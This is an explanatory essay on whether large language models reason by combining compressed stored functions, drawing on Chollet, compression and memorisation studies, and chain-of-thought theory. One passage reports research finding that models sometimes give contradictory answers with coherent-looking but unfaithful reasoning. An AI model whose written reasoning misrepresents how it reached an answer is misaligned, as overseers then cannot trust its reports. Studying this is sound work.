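# Do large language models reason by combining compressed functions? Theory, experiments and evidence from inside the models

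## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models translate, write software and do mathematics. In May 2026, one from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt, as John Pavlus recounts in the Quanta Magazine article *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The models learned to do these tasks through training, rather than by following procedures that programmers wrote, and researchers disagree about what exactly they learned.

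One account of how large language models work is that training compresses text into many input-output functions, such as one that maps a country to its capital, and that a prompt (the text a user types in) activates and combines some of them. The AI researcher François Chollet set out a version of this view in 2023 and 2024. Even if he is roughly right, it remains open whether combining functions can ever amount to reasoning, which here means applying a rule correctly to cases the model has never encountered.

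### From text to prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model learns by predicting the next token in human-written text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The parameters are numbers, billions of them in a large model, and after training they store whatever the model has retained from the text.

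Because all of this is arithmetic, the model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point in space. Chollet's account starts from a discovery about these vectors.

### Chollet's account

Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, an essay from October 2023, discusses word2vec, a small system that Mikolov and colleagues built at Google in 2013. Its training gave each word a vector and pushed the vectors of words that often occur together towards a dot product of 1. The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results; for vectors of equal length, it is largest when they point the same way. Although training had no other objective, the finished vectors supported a kind of arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for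 "queen".

A toy example with two numbers per word shows how this works. If the first number stands for royalty and the second for maleness, king is (1, 1), man is (0, 1), woman is (0, 0) and queen is (1, 0). Subtracting man from king gives (1, 0), and adding woman leaves that unchanged, so the result is queen. Real word vectors are far longer, and their individual numbers need not have such clear meanings, but the geometry is similar. Adding one fixed vector to a male noun leads to a point near its female counterpart. Chollet mentions other such vectors, including one for plurals and one that leads from a wild animal to the nearest pet.

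Adding a fixed vector is a very limited function because it makes the same shift wherever it starts. Chollet extends the idea from these shifts to functions of any complexity, which he calls "vector programs". Word2vec had a single processing layer, while a large language model has dozens and a more demanding training task, so it can store functions in which the change depends on the input in intricate ways. A fixed shift is enough to get from "cat" to "cats", but rewriting a poem in the style of Shakespeare requires choices about each word that depend on all the others. Both are mappings from vectors to vectors, and Chollet estimates that a large model contains millions of vector programs. He regards them as a by-product of compressing language, according to The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program*. Compression means describing data in fewer bits by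 exploiting its regularities. For example, a rule for plurals takes less space than a list of every plural. A neutral term for the result is "stored function", meaning any input-output mapping held in a model's parameters.

Chollet then compares the model to a continuous database of programs. An ordinary database returns one of its separate entries or nothing, whereas in this one a small move in the space changes the result slightly, and a point between two entries yields something between them. Reading off these in-between values is called interpolation, and it lets users get more out of the model than the training text contained. Chollet adds that some of the output will be inaccurate or meaningless, so interpolation accounts for hallucinations as well as successes on new inputs.

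Chollet's picture treats a prompt as a search query. Suppose a user types "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare" and pastes in a poem. The words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key, which picks out a location in the space of programs. "Shakespeare" and the poem are the inputs to the program found there. A prompt that begins "lyrically rephrase this text" leads to a neighbouring location, where the program behaves slightly differently. Chollet took this sensitivity as a sign that models do not understand requests, since both wordings convey the same task. This seems weak support, because a system that parsed requests perfectly might still treat "rewrite" and "lyrically rephrase" differently, and several rival accounts predict the same sensitivity. Chollet described the database picture as "only a mental model", one of several worth keeping in mind.

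By June 2024, Chollet had firmly concluded from this that language models on their own do only one of the two things people call reasoning. In a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he described them as a big "interpolative memory". He said they fetch a template and fill in new values, as someone who has learned the procedure for equations of the form ax + b = c does to solve 3x + 5 = 11. In his view they do not synthesise, which would mean working out that procedure for themselves while knowing only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide. He said they can also move between stored programs, but that this yields only local generalisation.

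*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines local generalisation as the ability to handle new points from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after dense exposure to examples. For example, an image classifier generalises locally when it sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalisation is the ability to handle a whole category of tasks, including situations the designers could not foresee. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before.

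Patel asked Chollet why this should matter, since a model trained on nearly everything might never meet a task outside its distribution and would then need only local generalisation. Chollet replied that no training set can cover everything that will come up, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world changes every day. He said he would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is truly new relative to its training data.

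Chollet changed his position six months later, after OpenAI's o3 scored well on ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark he designed to resist memorisation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that earlier models could only "memorize, fetch, apply". He argued that adapting to novelty takes a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program. In his view, earlier models had the functions, and the o-series added the ability to recombine them. He thought the new program was the written chain of intermediate steps that o3 searched for and then followed, though he admitted he was speculating about how o3 worked. Since December 2024, his claim of a local limit has therefore concerned models that answer in one go.

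The argument for that limit has a gap, because interpolating between functions is different from composing them. A point halfway between "capital of" and "currency of" gives, at best, a blend of the two. Composition applies one function to the output of another, so applying "capital of" to the output of "country that contains the Alhambra" gives Madrid. A store of functions that only interpolates would generalise only locally, as Chollet says, but it might generalise much further if the functions can take one another's outputs as inputs. Experiments can settle how far trained models do this, and much of the later evidence bears on that question.

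### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer has a vector at every token position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token and its position, then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back in. For example, Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

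Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head scores the tokens up to and including the current one and copies information from the high-scoring ones into the current stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of a text that begins "the cat sat on the mat" and continues "The cat". Certain heads match the second "cat" to the first, attend to the word that followed it, and so raise the probability of "sat". Neurons work on one position at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and adds more or less of its own fixed pattern, depending on how large the sum is. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns a stream x into x′ = x + heads(x), and then x′ into x″ = x′ + neurons(x′). After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last position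 into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

Chollet described attention as blending the vectors of tokens that already lie close together, and he derived the interpolative character of the whole space from that. But a head compares learned projections of the token vectors, a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each token it can attend to, as the review of the architecture in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) explains. Training can therefore produce a head that attends to a token quite unlike the current one, such as the subject of the sentence when the current token is a verb. The design does not confine a transformer to averages of nearby meanings. This doesn't prove that trained models do better than averaging, but it means that any such limit would come from what training finds.

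The stack of layers also allows composition, because a component in layer 20 can use the output of a component in layer 5. The depth of the stack limits the number of such steps in a single pass. Chain of thought loosens that limit because the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each token it writes becomes input for another run through the whole stack. Models that do this at length before answering are called reasoning models. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as showing their working.

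### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers can read every parameter of a model but cannot tell from the numbers alone how it works, so they rely on a few indirect methods. Their choice of method limits what they can conclude.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the model's internal activity, such as whether the current word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

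Ablation means removing or disabling a component and seeing what fails. It gives causal evidence, though the evidence is often imprecise. When many neurons jointly represent a concept, removing a few also disturbs other things, so the damage is hard to interpret.

Patching is more precise. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which should produce Berlin. The researcher then repeats the Germany run, but replaces one component's activity with its saved activity from the France run. If the output changes to Paris, that component carries information about the country, and the model uses it. Heads and neurons both add their output to the stream, so a researcher can swap one contribution and leave the others in place. Repeating the swap across many components can reveal a circuit, a set of components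 that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### What counts as logic-like

People use the word "reasoning" in many senses. In the Quanta Magazine essay, Pavlus takes it to mean reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. A narrower notion, logic-like behaviour, is easier to test. It means applying a rule by its form, whatever the content, and chaining such applications correctly.

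One rule of inference is that "if P, then Q" and "P" together yield "Q". From "if salmon are fish, then salmon can fly" and "salmon are fish", the rule yields "salmon can fly". The conclusion is false because the first premise is false, but the step is correct, and a system that rejects it is relying on what it has stored about salmon. "If P, then Q" and "Q" do not together yield "P", however plausible P may be. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P" contain the same parts but mean different things, so a system that registers only which concepts are present cannot tell them apart. Chaining means using the Q from one step as the P of the next. The definition leaves out consciousness, understanding and likeness to human thought.

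A model can meet this definition in its outputs, in its internal computation, in both or in neither. Researchers can test whether the outputs follow the rule, and use probes, ablation and patching to examine whether the computation does. Most work has focused on the outputs. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning in language models as something researchers observe mainly through behaviour.

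Addition shows that a system can give correct answers without computing them. There are only 100 pairs of single digits, so a table with 100 entries can store every sum. For ten-digit numbers there are about 81 billion billion pairs, and no training text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A model that adds randomly chosen pairs correctly is therefore not looking up whole answers. It might be using the carrying procedure taught in school, or it might be combining heuristics, partial rules such as "the result is even" or "the result is somewhere near 900", that together identify the answer often enough to score well. Accuracy alone will not always show which method the model uses.

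Millière and Buckner make the general point using the distinction in linguistics between performance and competence. A model may score well on a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. In one case they discuss, GPT-3, a model from 2020, matched nine-year-old children on stories about false beliefs, then did much worse when another researcher made small changes to the stories. A model may also have the right procedure and still make mistakes for incidental reasons. Millière and Buckner warn that saying a model "only predicts the next token" or "only multiplies matrices" can't settle whether it has an ability, because these descriptions are true of every language model, whatever mechanism it learned in training.

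A model's chain of thought is part of its output, and it may well help produce the answer, but it is not a full record of the computation, so inferring the mechanism from it requires caution. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% in one production model but was far lower in reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking.

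### Four kinds of novelty

A test of rule-following needs inputs that the model could not have memorised. Memorisation is retaining information about particular training examples that does not help with others. Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data, and it can be easy or impressive, depending on how those inputs differ from the training data. Researchers call inputs out-of-distribution when they differ systematically from the training data rather than being new samples of the same kind, but such inputs can pose very different challenges.

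The mildest form of novelty is a new item in a familiar pattern, such as an if-then argument about people whose names the model has never seen, or a sum with new digits. A stronger form is a new combination of known parts. McCoy and colleagues used such a combination to test their method, which approximates a network's internal vectors with an explicit formula. They fitted the formula to sentences in which the word "scientist" appeared but other words were always the subject, then checked it on sentences where "scientist" was the subject.

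Longer chains are a separate case, as when a model that has seen arguments of up to three steps faces one of thirty. Even if every step is of a familiar kind, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time will get all thirty right only about 74% of the time, assuming errors are independent. A model that fails on long chains may therefore have learned the rule but apply it slightly unreliably.

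A rule is new if the procedure itself is missing from the training data. A prompt can state such a rule outright, as the instructions for an invented game do, or leave the model to infer it from a few worked examples, as Chollet's ARC puzzles do. Inferring the rule is harder. Most "new" rules consist of old pieces, so one can usually argue that a rule is just a new combination of known parts. Claims about novelty therefore often depend on how an author separates new rules from new combinations.

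*On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes situations new to the system from situations new to both the system and its developers. The distinction matters because developers may have built in knowledge of situations they anticipated. For language models, even novelty to the system is hard to establish, because the training text is enormous and a search for exact matches can miss a paraphrased test question.

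### The main positions

Four views of what training produces recur in the debate. In 2023 and 2024, Chollet held that models retrieve stored programs and interpolate between neighbouring ones. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, leans towards the view that training produces a collection of heuristics. Her *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) found no strong evidence that language models form abstract internal models of the world, and pointed to evidence that their abilities come from large "bags of heuristics" instead. In August 2026, she still held that AI does not reason as humans do, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) puts forward a more generous hypothesis about neural networks in general, that training finds real algorithms. McCoy and colleagues defend emergent symbolic structure,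 the idea that a network's vectors implicitly encode symbols bound to roles, such as "cats" as subject and "dogs" as object.

These views overlap. A heuristic is a small stored function, an algorithm can operate on symbols bound to roles, and one model might add numbers by one method and draw inferences by another. They still imply different patterns of failure. If models mostly interpolate, accuracy should fall as inputs move away from the training data. If they rely on heuristics, errors should be patchy, appearing where the partial rules don't apply or conflict. If they have learned an algorithm or bind symbols to roles, accuracy should depend little on content, and patching should reveal the components that carry out the computation.

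## Theory of compression: what a model can store and why it must share

Chollet regards stored functions as a by-product of compressing language. This is compression in the literal sense, because training reduces the number of bits needed to encode the training text. A model has far too little room to store that text item by item, which is a reason to expect shared functions, although a function can save space without being the correct rule.

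### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. A good code gives more likely tokens shorter codewords. The ideal length for a token that the model gives probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the ideal length for the text is the sum of the ideal lengths for its tokens.

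Take "The capital of France is Paris", with each word as one token, and suppose a model assigns these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| capital | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| of | 1/2 | 1 |
| France | 1/32 | 5 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| Paris | 1/256 | 8 |

The sentence takes 30 bits to encode. An untrained model that gave equal probability to all 65,536 tokens in its vocabulary would need 16 bits per token, or 96 in total. The 8 bits for "Paris" are what we would expect from a model that predicts some capital city but not which one. Once training has stored the function from country to capital, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.98. The word then needs only 0.03 bits, and the whole sentence about 22. The model saves a similar number of bits whenever a text names the capital of a country it has just mentioned.

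Arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to turn text into a compressed file. The encoder starts with the line from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a stretch as wide as its probability. It keeps the stretch of the actual token, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the letters AIXI. "A" has probability 0.45 and leaves the stretch from 0 to 0.45. "I" has probability 0.6 after "A" and narrows this to the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36. The final width equals the probability of the whole text, and the file stores a number inside that final stretch, which takes about −log₂ of the width in bits. The receiver runs the same model, divides the line in the same way and recovers each token by finding which stretch contains the number.

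The training loss of a language model is this code length averaged over tokens, so every adjustment that lowers the loss shortens the code for the training text.

Delétang and colleagues tested this with the models available in 2023. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG and 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images, so compressing text well is not enough to compress images. Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed during the tests, so the regularities it used must have come from its training or from earlier in the same 2,048-byte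 chunk.

These rates leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. Llama 2's parameters take up 14 gigabytes, and counting them raises its rate on Wikipedia from 8.9% to 1,408.9%. The total length of a dataset D sent with the help of a model M is L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. The minimum description length principle says to choose the model that minimises this sum. Ordinary training lowers only the second term.

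### How much a model can store

A model can give a training example a short code for two different reasons. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text stating that 2¹⁰⁰ is 1267650600228229401496703205376. Encoding these 31 digits without a model takes about 103 bits. A trained model may need almost none, either because it retained this example or because it can calculate powers of two.

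To separate memorisation from generalisation, Morris and colleagues use a reference model that approximates the general patterns in the data. They define the unintended memorisation of an example as the number of bits needed to encode it using the reference model alone, minus the number needed using both the reference and the trained model. In practice, they compute the second number from whichever model gives the example the higher probability. If the reference model can already predict the example, the trained model saves no further bits, and the example's short code counts as generalisation.

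They measured capacity on random data, which have no patterns to generalise from, so a model could compress them only by memorising them. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits and every sequence 704. They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The models memorised small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total amount stored levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Across all the models, the limit averaged about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

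With real text, performance on new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer hold examples individually has to share information between them. They also gave models the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether the models completed it exactly. Models trained on very small sets completed every training sequence. As the sets grew, the rate fell until models completed training sequences no more often than sequences they had never seen.

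At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token. Even if good prediction compressed each token to one bit, the training text would still take up about 520 times the model's capacity.

Extending the estimate this far is uncertain. The largest model in the capacity tests was 400 times smaller, and the figure is a lower bound because training may not find the best way to store the data. The figure also depends on what the model has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a finished model.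 But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact number, because a parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information. Eight billion parameters can therefore hold at most 128 billion bits, which is less than a hundredth of the information in the training text at one bit per token.

However, a model that cannot store everything can predict badly instead of sharing, for example by getting rare facts wrong. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, tested more directly whether shared structure saves space. They trained one-layer transformers on invented facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the narrowest model that could learn a whole set. In some sets the facts were random. In others, every fact implied its reverse, as with siblings, or one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother of" follows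 from "mother of" and "parent of". With 360 or more facts, the structured sets fitted into narrower models than the random ones.

The reduction in width depended on careful training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, all three kinds of set needed the same width. The model could have used the structure to store the facts in less width, but this training didn't find that solution. They also tested only facts that were in the training data, so the smaller size is evidence of shared storage but doesn't show whether a model could work out who someone's grandmother is when that fact was left out of training.

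The same study disputes that capacity grows in simple proportion to parameter count, since the width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. That conclusion depends a good deal on which parameters are counted. In the largest test, 99% of the parameters were in the table that holds a vector for each entity. With the table included, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all sets of at least 1,560 facts.

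### A grammar measured in bits

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) built an artificial language in which one can calculate exactly how many bits a rule saves, which nobody knows for ordinary text. The language has 60 tokens in six categories of ten: A, B, C, D, E and U. A grammatical string has one token from each of the categories A to E, in that order, and a U token at either the beginning or the end.

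Before a model has learned anything, each of the six positions could hold any of the 60 tokens, so encoding a string takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar only needs to specify one of ten tokens at each position, plus one bit for the place of the U, which takes 6 × log₂ 10 + 1 = 20.93 bits. The grammar saves 14.51 bits on every string, including strings that were not in its training data. Storing which token belongs to which category takes about 140 bits, so the total saving exceeds the storage needed after ten strings.

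Memorisation can save a little more. The training data contained half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE sequences, so a model that also stored which half would save one more bit on each training string. The list takes about 100,000 bits, but each sequence appeared in 20 training strings, one for every choice and placement of the U token, so the list saves a million bits in total. The shortest full description of the training data therefore includes it. A model that relied on the list would assign zero probability to the other half of the language.

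Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of transformer on this language. At first, the number of bits needed to encode familiar and held-out strings fell together towards 20.93 in all three. The smallest model stayed near that level. In the largest, the number then fell below 20.93 for familiar strings and rose far above it for held-out ones. The middle model changed in the same direction, but more slowly. This roughly matches the capacity estimate. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the models' dimensions suggest capacities of about 6,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits, so only the largest could easily store the list.

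Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Morris and colleagues, who wrote that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because Morris and colleagues mostly compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training. Both found that a model with spare capacity ends up memorising. But generalisation began almost at once on this grammar, so here it did not depend on capacity being full.

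A companion experiment is relevant to Chollet's picture of a continuous space of programs. In a second language, M tokens always came before N tokens, and P tokens before Q tokens. Wang and colleagues fed the models artificial vectors from the empty space between the M tokens and the P tokens. Early in training, the models predicted N for vectors nearer the M tokens and Q for vectors nearer the P tokens, and the prediction changed smoothly in between. This is interpolation in Chollet's sense, and it appeared alongside correct predictions for held-out pairs. After long training, the largest model no longer showed this pattern, and it gave N a very low probability even for a vector at the centre of the M tokens.

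These results cover new combinations of familiar tokens. The grammar never changed, so the experiments did not test rules that were missing from the training data.

### Learning as a search for short programs

In January 2026, Furman went further than the capacity argument and proposed that deep learning works because it is a tractable search for short programs that explain the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It combines the predictions of every possible program, giving a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ. If some program of 1,000 bits predicts a text well, the weighted mixture needs at most 1,000 bits more than that program to encode the text, however long the text is. But no computer can do the full calculation, and known approximations take exponential time.

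Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each work on a few inputs. His main evidence comes from networks in which researchers have found such pieces, including one that went through grokking. He also argues that the number of parameters a network needs to approximate arbitrary functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while functions that a reasonably small logical circuit can compute need only a reasonably small network. Since networks of practical size do learn to classify images, Furman infers that such tasks have the step-by-step structure of a program.

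He also discusses a 2017 experiment in which an image network generalised well when trained on correctly labelled pictures but, with the same capacity, memorised the training set when the labels were random. On Furman's reading, training produced a short program where one existed and a long one, in effect a lookup table, where none did.

Independent work gives some support for this kind of preference. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes work on networks whose parameters are set at random. Many settings produce the same function, and the probability of getting a given function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. Why simple functions should generalise is less clear. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but nobody has proved one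 for the simplicity of an individual model.

One reader of Furman's essay objected that a neural network already is a program, and that all networks with the same architecture have the same length, so the search must really be for simple functions. Furman replied that there is a level between the network and the function it computes. A network with neurons that never fire, for instance, contains a smaller "effective program". He added that two networks can compute the same function and still develop differently under further training. This seems right, but he concedes that nobody has a precise definition of an effective program. Parameters vary continuously, and there is no obvious point at which one program turns into another.

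The same reader doubted that a general preference for simplicity could fully explain why networks generalise, because the choice of architecture also matters. Another commenter, who had trained in program synthesis, found the thesis nearly trivial, since fitting programs to data is a kind of curve fitting. Furman answered that the surprising part is the breadth of the search, which could in principle reach almost any efficiently computable function.

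The most damaging objection is that training fails to find some short programs. A commenter recalled an experiment in which a network had to classify several images and report whether the number of positive answers was odd. It stopped learning at around four images, but could manage up to 20 when training also rewarded the individual classifications. Furman agreed that there is a large gap here and gave pseudorandom number generators as a starker example. These programs can be very short, but if ordinary training could discover them from their output, it would break modern cryptography. At most, then, training favours short programs that it can reach through a series of small improvements. This is a much weaker claim than Solomonoff's ideal might suggest, and it means that whether training finds a rule depends on whether the rule's pieces are useful on their own.

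### The cheapest rule and the true rule

Even a perfect search for the shortest description would not always return the true rule. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, analyse learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to encode the data using it. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves half a bit of uncertainty per example, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves none. The shortcut gives the shorter total until there are 1,800 examples, after which the true rule does. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks followed much the same path from simple to complex features as an ideal compressor.

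More data helps in this example because the shortcut sometimes fails. If it never failed in the training data, no amount of data would make the true rule give a shorter total description than the shortcut. Kasetty and colleagues also describe cases where extra data does harm by making a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, examined what happens when true and false rules compete. He trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of all the possible wrong ones. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it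 scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when he compared only solutions of equal length. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast.

In Krestnikov's experiment, whether models dropped an error depended on whether they could learn to predict it from the problem. He first argued that models drop random errors because these take more bits to describe, but he later withdrew that explanation. When he varied the length of a false rule by giving it between 1 and 64 stored constants, the preference for the correct answer did not grow with the length. Models did slightly prefer the truth to one simple false rule, for reasons he could not explain. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that models prefer a rule because it is true, and a consistent false rule is as much a stored function as a correct one.

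The usual training objectives can also fail to favour a correct rule. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied a simple formal language. According to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), its strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and the learner was an LSTM, an older type of network. Lan and colleagues showed that a setting of the weights that captures the rule perfectly is not an optimum of the usual objectives, even with added penalties on large weights, which many researchers expect to favour simple solutions. It became an optimum when they used minimum description length as the objective, which also penalises the complexity of the network. Language models train without that complexity term, so any preference they have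 for short rules must come from somewhere else, such as limited capacity or the way parameters map to functions.

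## Theory of combination: how learned steps can cover unseen cases

Storing the pieces of a rule saves space and may also let a model solve problems absent from its training data, because a few pieces can combine in many ways. Theorists have worked out how many examples a model would need to do this, how many steps it can chain in a single pass, and which rules it is likely to extend to longer inputs.

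### Few steps, many solutions

Suppose a type of problem has solutions that pass through ten stages, with two possible intermediate results at each stage, and either result can lead to either result at the next. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete solutions but only 36 transitions, four for each of the nine gaps between stages. A learner that memorised whole solutions would have to see all 1,024, whereas one that stored transitions would need to see only four solutions to cover all 36 transitions. Those four are the solution that always takes the first result, the one that always takes the second, and the two that alternate.

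*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) applies this idea to chain of thought. Suppose the next token in a written solution depends only on the last c tokens. Every run of c tokens is then a node in a graph, called a de Bruijn graph, and every valid next token is an edge to another node. If c is 2 and the last two tokens are "x y", writing "z" leads from the node "x y" to the node "y z". A solution is a path from a starting node to an answer node, and a model that has learned the edges can follow paths it has never seen.

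Nadgir and colleagues proved that covering most paths takes few training examples. They count a path as covered if each of its edges appears somewhere in the training data. If the graph has |E| edges and the training paths are drawn at random, on average at most |E|/ε training paths are enough to cover all but a fraction ε of the possible paths.

To prove this, let p be the share of all paths that use a particular edge. After t random paths, that edge is still missing with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, and while it is missing, it leaves at most a share p of the paths uncovered. Its expected contribution to the uncovered share is at most p(1 − p)ᵗ. Summed over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, this bound comes to exactly 1 for any p, so all the edges together contribute at most |E|. The factor 1/ε comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be much larger than its average.

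For the ten-stage problem and ε = 5%, the bound is 36/0.05 = 720 paths, not far below the total of 1,024. The number actually needed is much lower. Each edge lies on a quarter of the paths, so the expected uncovered share after t paths is at most 9 × (3/4)ᵗ, which falls below 5% at 19 paths. The bound is more useful for larger problems, where it is a much smaller fraction of the total. With thirty stages, there are 116 edges and about 1.07 billion paths, and the bound is 116/0.05 = 2,320 paths.

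Short examples can also be enough for long problems. Every path in the staged example has the same length, but de Bruijn graphs contain shortcuts, because replacing c tokens one by one turns any context into any other. Nadgir and colleagues proved that in one family of these graphs, every edge lies on a path of at most 2c + 1 steps. For a vocabulary of 20 tokens, c = 2, and two starting and two answer nodes, their formulas give at most 4,200 edges and at least 601 million paths. The longest path has at least 34 steps, but every edge lies on a path of five steps or fewer.

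These theorems concern which edges appear in the data, but a transformer might still fail to learn those edges as separate steps. To test this, Nadgir and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 800,000 parameters, on random paths through such graphs. They counted a path as learned if the model gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely. To learn 95% of all paths, the models needed roughly seven times as many training paths as the graph had edges. In the most extreme case, a model learned over 95% of the possible paths from training data that contained only one in a hundred billion of them. Models trained only on short paths also learned some considerably longer ones.

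A model that had memorised whole paths could not have done this. But the edges in these graphs are arbitrary, so a model can learn an edge only from training data that contains it. Logic-like behaviour also requires applying rules to unseen content. For example, an if-then argument about a person with an unfamiliar name contains contexts that are not in the graph, so the theorems give no reason to expect the model to continue it correctly. To do so, the model would have to recognise that different contexts follow the same pattern.

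One of the experiments suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. Nadgir and colleagues cut each path into blocks of 4, 8 or 16 tokens and relabelled the tokens using a different fixed scheme for each block, so that a 4 might stay a 4 in the first block but become a 1 in the second. A learner that worked out the schemes could still recover the original graph, but the same transition now looked different in every block. The number of examples the transformers needed grew with the number of transitions visible in the relabelled text, so they apparently learned each relabelled version separately instead of finding the shorter description of the data. Larger models might do better, especially with less artificial regularities, but structure that is explicit in the text is much easier to learn.

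### Writing down the current state

A solution can make its structure explicit by restating the current state of the problem. To solve −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122, one can write "subtract 10 from both sides" and then the new equation, −4(2x + 13) = −132. The last few tokens then contain everything needed for the next step. If the solution lists only the operations, the model has to work out the current equation from the original problem and all the operations so far.

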